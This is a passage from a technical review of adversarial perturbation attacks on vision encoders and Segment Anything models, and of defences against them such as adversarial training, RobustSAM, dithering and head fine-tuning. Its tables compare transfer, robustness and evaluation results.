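| Same encoder, segmentation | 80.8% | 14.1% |
| DINO encoder, classification | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| MAE encoder, classification | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| MSN encoder, classification | 85.8% | 84.8% |

(The last three rows use a different set of photographs, and the scores in the segmentation row are mIoU.)

Attacks lost some effectiveness when the task changed but the encoder stayed the same. They lost nearly all of it when only the encoder changed, even though all four encoders are vision transformers of about the same size. At least at this low strength, sharing an encoder seems to matter far more for transfer than sharing a task.

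In one exception, images made on the DINO encoder reduced the accuracy on MSN to 54.5%, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern in which pairs are susceptible. Stronger attacks also transferred. These raised the average change to about 6.4 brightness levels and used SIA, which applies random transformations to blocks of the image at each step. Perturbations made on the iBOT encoder, with no knowledge of the task, reduced accuracy to 17.9% on MSN, 13.5% on MAE and 39.2% on DINOv2. Separate encoders therefore hinder a modest attack much more than one designed for transfer.

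Pulfer and colleagues also varied something that the studies of models built on SAM did not, the amount of fine-tuning on one task. They attacked three public encoders and measured the classification accuracy of models that they had tuned from them:

| Encoder | Not tuned | Tuned with LoRA | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

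LoRA offered almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the inherited weakness. The second result is hard to reconcile with SAM-Road, which retrained SAM's whole encoder and still lost most of its roads under VeSCA. However, VeSCA was designed for transfer and had a larger budget (10/255), while this attack was plain PGD. Full fine-tuning can also range from a slight adjustment to a thorough retraining. I expect a stronger attack would regain some effectiveness against the fully tuned model, but the experiment suggests that the amount of tuning matters a great deal.

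### Explanations, and which of them have been tested

The usual explanation for failed transfer is that the two tasks use different features. A classifier can recognise a zebra from its stripes without finding the animal's outline, but a segmentation model needs the outline. The features are probably not entirely different, since the success of dispersion reduction suggests that the tasks share many internal features. Developers of robust segmentation models use this overlap when they start from robust classifiers. The tasks may instead rely on the same features to different degrees, but nobody has tested this by measuring which features each attack destroys.

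Another difference is that classification pools features across the image, while segmentation labels each pixel. The two heads on DINOv2 nearly test the effect of this difference. They share the encoder's weights, its training data and the image size, so the reason 40.6% of the labels survived the segmentation attack must lie in the heads or the losses. A cleaner test would put a pooled head and a per-patch head with identical weights on the same encoder, so that only the averaging differed.

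Some direct evidence, mostly from other settings, suggests that differences in resolution hinder transfer. Gurbaxani and Mishra's tennis ball example shows that slight cropping can defeat a fragile attack, and Gu and colleagues' perturbations failed at half size even on the network used to create them. The problem could be severe for SAM. A typical ImageNet classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, while SAM enlarges its input until the longer side measures 1,024 pixels. A pattern that fills one 16-by-16-pixel patch in such a classifier would therefore stretch to about 73 pixels per side and cover about 21 of SAM's patches. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the image size. The standard remedy is to resize images at random during the attack, but dispersion reduction outperformed an attack that already does this, so scale is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

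Training data is the least supported explanation for how well attacks transfer between classification and segmentation. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to name the main object in a photograph, while those trained on SA-1B learn to outline everything without naming it. Isolating the effect of the data would require training one architecture for both tasks, first on the same photographs and then on different photographs for each task.

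## Defences and how they have been tested

The best-established defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model throughout its training and teach it the correct output for the attacked images. For a segmentation network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and correct label maps $y$, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

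Adversarial training solves the inner problem with an ordinary attack and the outer one with ordinary training. Every update to the weights changes which perturbations work, so the developer has to keep computing new ones. According to Croce and colleagues, training with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ times the compute of normal training. Meta used 256 GPUs to train SAM, so adversarial training with five steps would occupy the same machines for about six times as long. SAM also needs a prompt before there is a correct mask, so the attack inside the training loop must either choose prompts or target the embedding.

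Croce and colleagues tried using the losses that strengthen attacks on segmentation for adversarial training, but gained nothing over cross-entropy. Their Jensen–Shannon loss, for example, nearly ignores pixels that the model gets confidently wrong, which are the ones a developer needs to correct.

### Starting from a robust classifier

Developers usually start a segmentation network from an encoder that someone has already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues started from a classifier that had itself gone through adversarial training, many of which are free to download, and then did adversarial training for segmentation as usual. They trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested with SEA, their ensemble of three attacks. Each cell of the table gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU on VOC, in per cent. The cost column follows from the $k+1$ rule and counts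 50 epochs (passes through the data) of normal training as 1:

| Starting encoder | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
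| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the ordinary start produced no robustness at all, while the robust start kept 86.7% of pixels correct at 4/255. In general, the robust start did about as well in 50 epochs as the ordinary one did in 300, for a sixth of the compute. (The saving leaves out the cost of the robust classifier, which somebody else has already paid.)

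ADE20K, which has many more classes, was much harder. The best network with a convolutional encoder had an mIoU of 31.7% on clean images, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. A network with a small transformer encoder, the same general type as SAM's, scored 28.7%, 14.9% and 5.3%.

Croce and colleagues did not try the method on SAM. The method starts segmentation training from robust weights, so a developer could not apply it to the released model without repeating SAM's training on its 1.1 billion masks.

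### Stronger tests of the same models

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* re-tested 22 adversarially trained networks. The study ran ten attacks on every image at a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. It began because earlier results looked suspicious. Robust classifiers normally lose accuracy on clean images, yet several published segmentation models seemed to have become robust with almost no such loss.

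These are some of the results on VOC. *Pooled* mIoU combines the pixels of all test images before computing each class's IoU, and *per-image* mIoU averages over the images:

| Network and training | Pooled, clean | Pooled, attacked | Per image, clean | Per image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, normal training | 68.9% | 0.0% | 70.7% | 0.0% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT (half of the images attacked) | 67.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
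| PSPNet, SegPGD (half attacked) | 51.6% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.1% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD (all attacked) | 23.3% | 5.9% | 36.1% | 13.3% |
| UPerNet, robust start (all attacked) | 72.1% | 32.8% | 74.1% | 13.2% |

Every network tested that had been trained on an equal mix of attacked and clean images had practically no robustness, including those trained with DDC-AT, one of the first adversarial training methods designed for segmentation. Training only on attacked images gave PSPNet some robustness but severely reduced its performance on clean images. Its pixel accuracy under attack was 46%, but most of the correctly classified pixels were background, and accuracy on object pixels was only 9%.

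The last row is one of Croce and colleagues' own models. Its pooled score held up well compared with the 34.6% they had measured themselves. The per-image score is far worse because it also reflects the small objects that the attacks delete. The new attacks overturned the claims for the older models, whereas this model's weakness showed up mainly because of the new way of averaging.

Using a variety of attacks mattered as much as using strong ones. On a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT for street scenes, DAG with its smaller step size reduced the per-image mIoU only from 49.6% to 45.3%, while an attack on the cosine similarity between the network's raw scores and the correct labels reduced it to 0.6%. Testing with DAG alone would have made this network look robust. Other attacks were stronger than the cosine attack against networks trained entirely on attacked images, so no single attack would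 have been enough.

### Training with the Erosion Attack

These results make it hard to know what to think of newer training methods. Song and colleagues used EroSeg, their attack that begins with the least certain pixels, to train DeepLabV3 and PSPNet. With seven attack steps per update, the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on VOC was as follows:

| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
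| Normal | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial, with EroSeg | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

Networks trained with EroSeg scored 5.7 points higher than those trained with PGD on clean images, and less than two points higher on attacked ones. The gain on clean images is probably real. The attacked scores are much less certain, because doubling the number of PGD steps to 20 lowered the score of every adversarially trained network in the table by about 13 points, and there is no reason to think that scores would stop falling with more steps.

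Song and colleagues also tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was weaker than PGD in their tests. They report no scores for the trained networks under EroSeg, although it had damaged undefended networks more than PGD had. Their training adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, which resembles the mixture that failed in the re-test. Until someone runs SEA or a similar set of attacks on these networks, 26.6% is only an upper limit on their score under attack.

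### Adapting a small part of SAM

Long and colleagues avoid full adversarial training because of its cost and because a large pretrained model can forget what it knew. Their defence, RobustSAM, changes only 512 numbers. They take the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder and factor each weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W=U\,P\,V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$ are directions in the layer's input and output, and the diagonal matrix $P$ holds the *singular values*, which set how much the layer scales the input's component along each direction. Training adjusts only $P$, using adversarial examples made from VOC photographs. Minimizing the loss raises the mask scores at the pixels of the correct object.

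Suppose a layer has two directions, both with a singular value of 1, and an existing perturbation shifts the signal along the second by 4. Lowering the second singular value to 0.25 reduces the shift to 1. But an attacker who computes a new perturbation can shift the signal along the first direction, whose singular value is still 1.

The table gives the mIoU of SAM and then of RobustSAM. The attacks had a budget of 16/255:

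| Test | VOC | COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, clicks | 53.5% → 71.3% | 38.1% → 54.8% | 32.0% → 28.7% |
| Clean images, boxes | 87.1% → 80.9% | 78.8% → 64.2% | 94.0% → 74.0% |
| Attack on a click | 29.5% → 50.8% | 26.9% → 47.1% | 23.7% → 52.2% |
| Attack on a box | 16.9% → 39.5% | 11.7% → 37.2% | 17.2% → 41.5% |
| Attack on shared channels | 6.4% → 35.0% | 5.9% → 29.6% | 8.1% → 36.0% |

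Scores on attacked images rose by at least 20 points in every case, but scores on clean images fell by 6 to 20 points with boxes, SAM's most reliable prompt. With clicks, RobustSAM improved on clean VOC and COCO images, presumably because it learned in training to segment the whole object, as annotators do, rather than a part of it. Some of the improvement on attacked images may have the same cause and little to do with resisting the perturbation.

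Other ways of adapting SAM on the same adversarial images did worse with box prompts on clean images. With LoRA, SAM scored 58.0% on SA-1B, though it resisted the click and box attacks there better than RobustSAM did. With nearly all of its weights retrained, it scored only 8.6%. That looks like severe forgetting, but 500 epochs on a few VOC images may be a bad way to retrain a whole model.

The larger problem is that Long and colleagues define success as recovering the correct masks for a fixed set of adversarial images. Their main text describes no attack recomputed on the adapted model. The scores therefore show that RobustSAM copes with perturbations made for a different model, which is useful against an attacker who has only the public SAM, but not how it would fare against an attacker who has RobustSAM.

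*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) uses adversarial tuning to improve SAM's ordinary segmentation rather than to defend it against attacks. They fine-tuned SAM on "natural adversarial examples", realistic pictures that it handles badly. According to *ASAM*'s project page, this took eight GPUs and 1% of the SA-1B data. Li and colleagues report improvements on ordinary segmentation tasks, so these results are not evidence of robustness to a perturbation with a fixed budget per pixel.

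### Changing the image before the encoder

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and process each image first to try to destroy the perturbation. This takes little compute and works with any encoder. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

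With three levels, the permitted values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the method subtracts the extra 27.5 from neighbours it has not yet processed. If an attacker has raised the value to 103, it still becomes 127.5, but the method subtracts only 24.5 from the neighbours. This moves the perturbation from the pixel to its neighbours, where it may or may not change the rounding. A Gaussian blur then smooths out the resulting dots.

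Belousov and colleagues used DINOv2 for four tasks and the vision-language model PaliGemma for captions and questions, with a budget of 3/255. The table gives the clean score and then the score under SIA, the attack with random block transformations, which the defences found hardest to stop:

| Task | No defence | Blur only | Three-level dithering and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 94.9% → 0.4% | 90.8% → 69.7% | 90.8% → 79.6% |
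| Segmentation (mIoU) | 79.3% → 21.3% | 71.2% → 57.5% | 72.1% → 64.6% |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.55 → 4.11 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.80 |
| Finding matching photographs (precision) | 84.5% → 0.6% | 82.1% → 75.1% | 77.1% → 71.7% |
| Captions (SPICE score) | 24.9 → 5.8 | 18.8 → 16.5 | 18.7 → 16.6 |
| Open-ended questions (accuracy) | 77.1% → 32.7% | 66.9% → 61.5% | 66.9% → 61.7% |

Adding dithering to blur clearly helped in the first three tasks. In the other three, blur alone did as well or better. Segmentation lost seven points on clean images. Belousov and colleagues did not test SAM, but a loss like this would be a concern there because users often want SAM for its precise edges.

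The dithering defence was tested against an attacker who knows about it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker rounds the image during the attack but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Classification accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, and segmentation from 64.6% to 63.2%.

However, the attack seems to have worked badly. When the attacker rounded to three levels at every step, as the defence does, accuracy rose to 89.9%. The same rounding weakened the attack even on the undefended model, where accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%. Knowing more about a defence can't make the best possible attack worse, so the optimisation must have failed. The attack as described also leaves out the blur, although blurring is a linear operation and an attacker can compute its gradient exactly.

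Croce and colleagues point out that earlier defences of this kind for segmentation faced only limited attacks, and that stronger attacks defeated similar defences for classifiers.

On SAM3, cruder changes to the image failed to stop AdvPCS, even though the attacker made no special effort to get around them. Zhou and colleagues tested two standard corruptions, one that adds spatter and one that alters colour saturation. Clean mIoU dropped from about 70% to 40% at the highest severity, and attacked mIoU was below 15% at every severity. They also *pruned* the model, removing up to 60% of its weights, but clean mIoU then fell below 5%, too low for the model to be useful.

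### Three defences for SAM3

Wang and colleagues tried more plausible defences against their own universal perturbation, UCD. For still images, they tested two:

- *Prompt ensembling* asks SAM3 for the same thing in four ways, such as "all dogs" and "the visible dogs", and keeps the candidates whose average score passes the threshold.
- *Head fine-tuning* freezes the image and text encoders and retrains the later layers, including those that compute the presence score, on clean and perturbed images together.

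| Defence | Clean mask AP | Original perturbation | Perturbation retrained against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55 | 2.03 | – |
| Head fine-tuning | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

Prompt ensembling lowered the score on clean images by more than the attack lowered the undefended model's score. Wang and colleagues note that ensembling reduces the drop caused by the attack, and it does in points, from 41 to 15. As a share of the clean score, however, the drop rises from 68% to 88%.

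Head fine-tuning looks better at first. It costs nothing on clean images, and against an attacker who knows the defence it apparently keeps more than half of the clean score. But 32.28 is not a measure of robustness, because the retrained perturbation is *weaker* than the old one. An attacker can always go back to the old one, so

$$\text{AP under the best attack}\;\le\;\min(20.84,\,32.28)=20.84$$

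That is two points better than no defence. The second score also counts mistakes on phrases that name absent things. Against the original perturbation, the defended model did slightly worse on this score (17.21) than the undefended one (20.49).

It is unclear why the retraining produced a weaker attack. UCD normally makes only 200 updates, and that may have been too few to train a new perturbation from scratch against the changed model. Starting from the old perturbation would have been an easy way to avoid the problem.

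The new head recovered little, even after training on perturbed images. The simplest explanation is that the frozen encoder still passes on corrupted features, and a head can't restore information that those features no longer contain. Another possibility is that the training was too light.

For video, Wang and colleagues tested a filter that drops an object's track unless its median score over recent frames stays above the threshold and its mask overlaps the previous accepted one. They perturbed the first frames of 15-frame clips and measured mask AP on the clean frames that followed:

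| Perturbed frames | No filter, clean | No filter, attacked | Filter, clean | Filter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 31.44 | 28.90 |
| First 7 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 31.41 | 30.86 |
| First 14 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 38.32 | 37.21 |

The filter removes nearly all of the attack's effect in the longer cases. But in every row, the unfiltered model scores higher under attack than the filtered model does when it isn't attacked, so a user would be better off without the filter.

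### Attackers who know the defence

The corruptions, pruning and prompt ensembling tried on SAM3 need no further testing, because they failed against perturbations made before the defence was added. This is the easiest test for a defence to pass, since a real attacker may obtain the defended model, or at least guess how it works, and adapt the attack.

By that standard, the evidence for SAM is very limited. Of these defences, only RobustSAM shows a large gain on attacked images, but its published scores come from a fixed set of perturbations. SAM3's retrained head is the only defence tested with a new attack computed against it, and that attack was weaker than the one it replaced. Both SAM3 studies also used universal perturbations, which did less damage than image-specific ones at the same budget in Croce and Hein's tests on the original SAM.

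Better tests would not be hard to run. For RobustSAM, a tester could repeat the shared-channel attack on the adapted encoder with newly selected channels, and also attack the whole embedding. For SAM3, a tester could continue training the old perturbation against the new head and keep whichever version does more damage.

The tester should also raise the perturbation budget until the model fails, as Croce and colleagues did with their own networks. If accuracy eventually drops to zero, the attack is getting useful information from the gradients, but if the model seems to withstand even enormous perturbations, its gradients are probably just hidden. For that case, they recommend adding gradient-free attacks, which SEA does not include.
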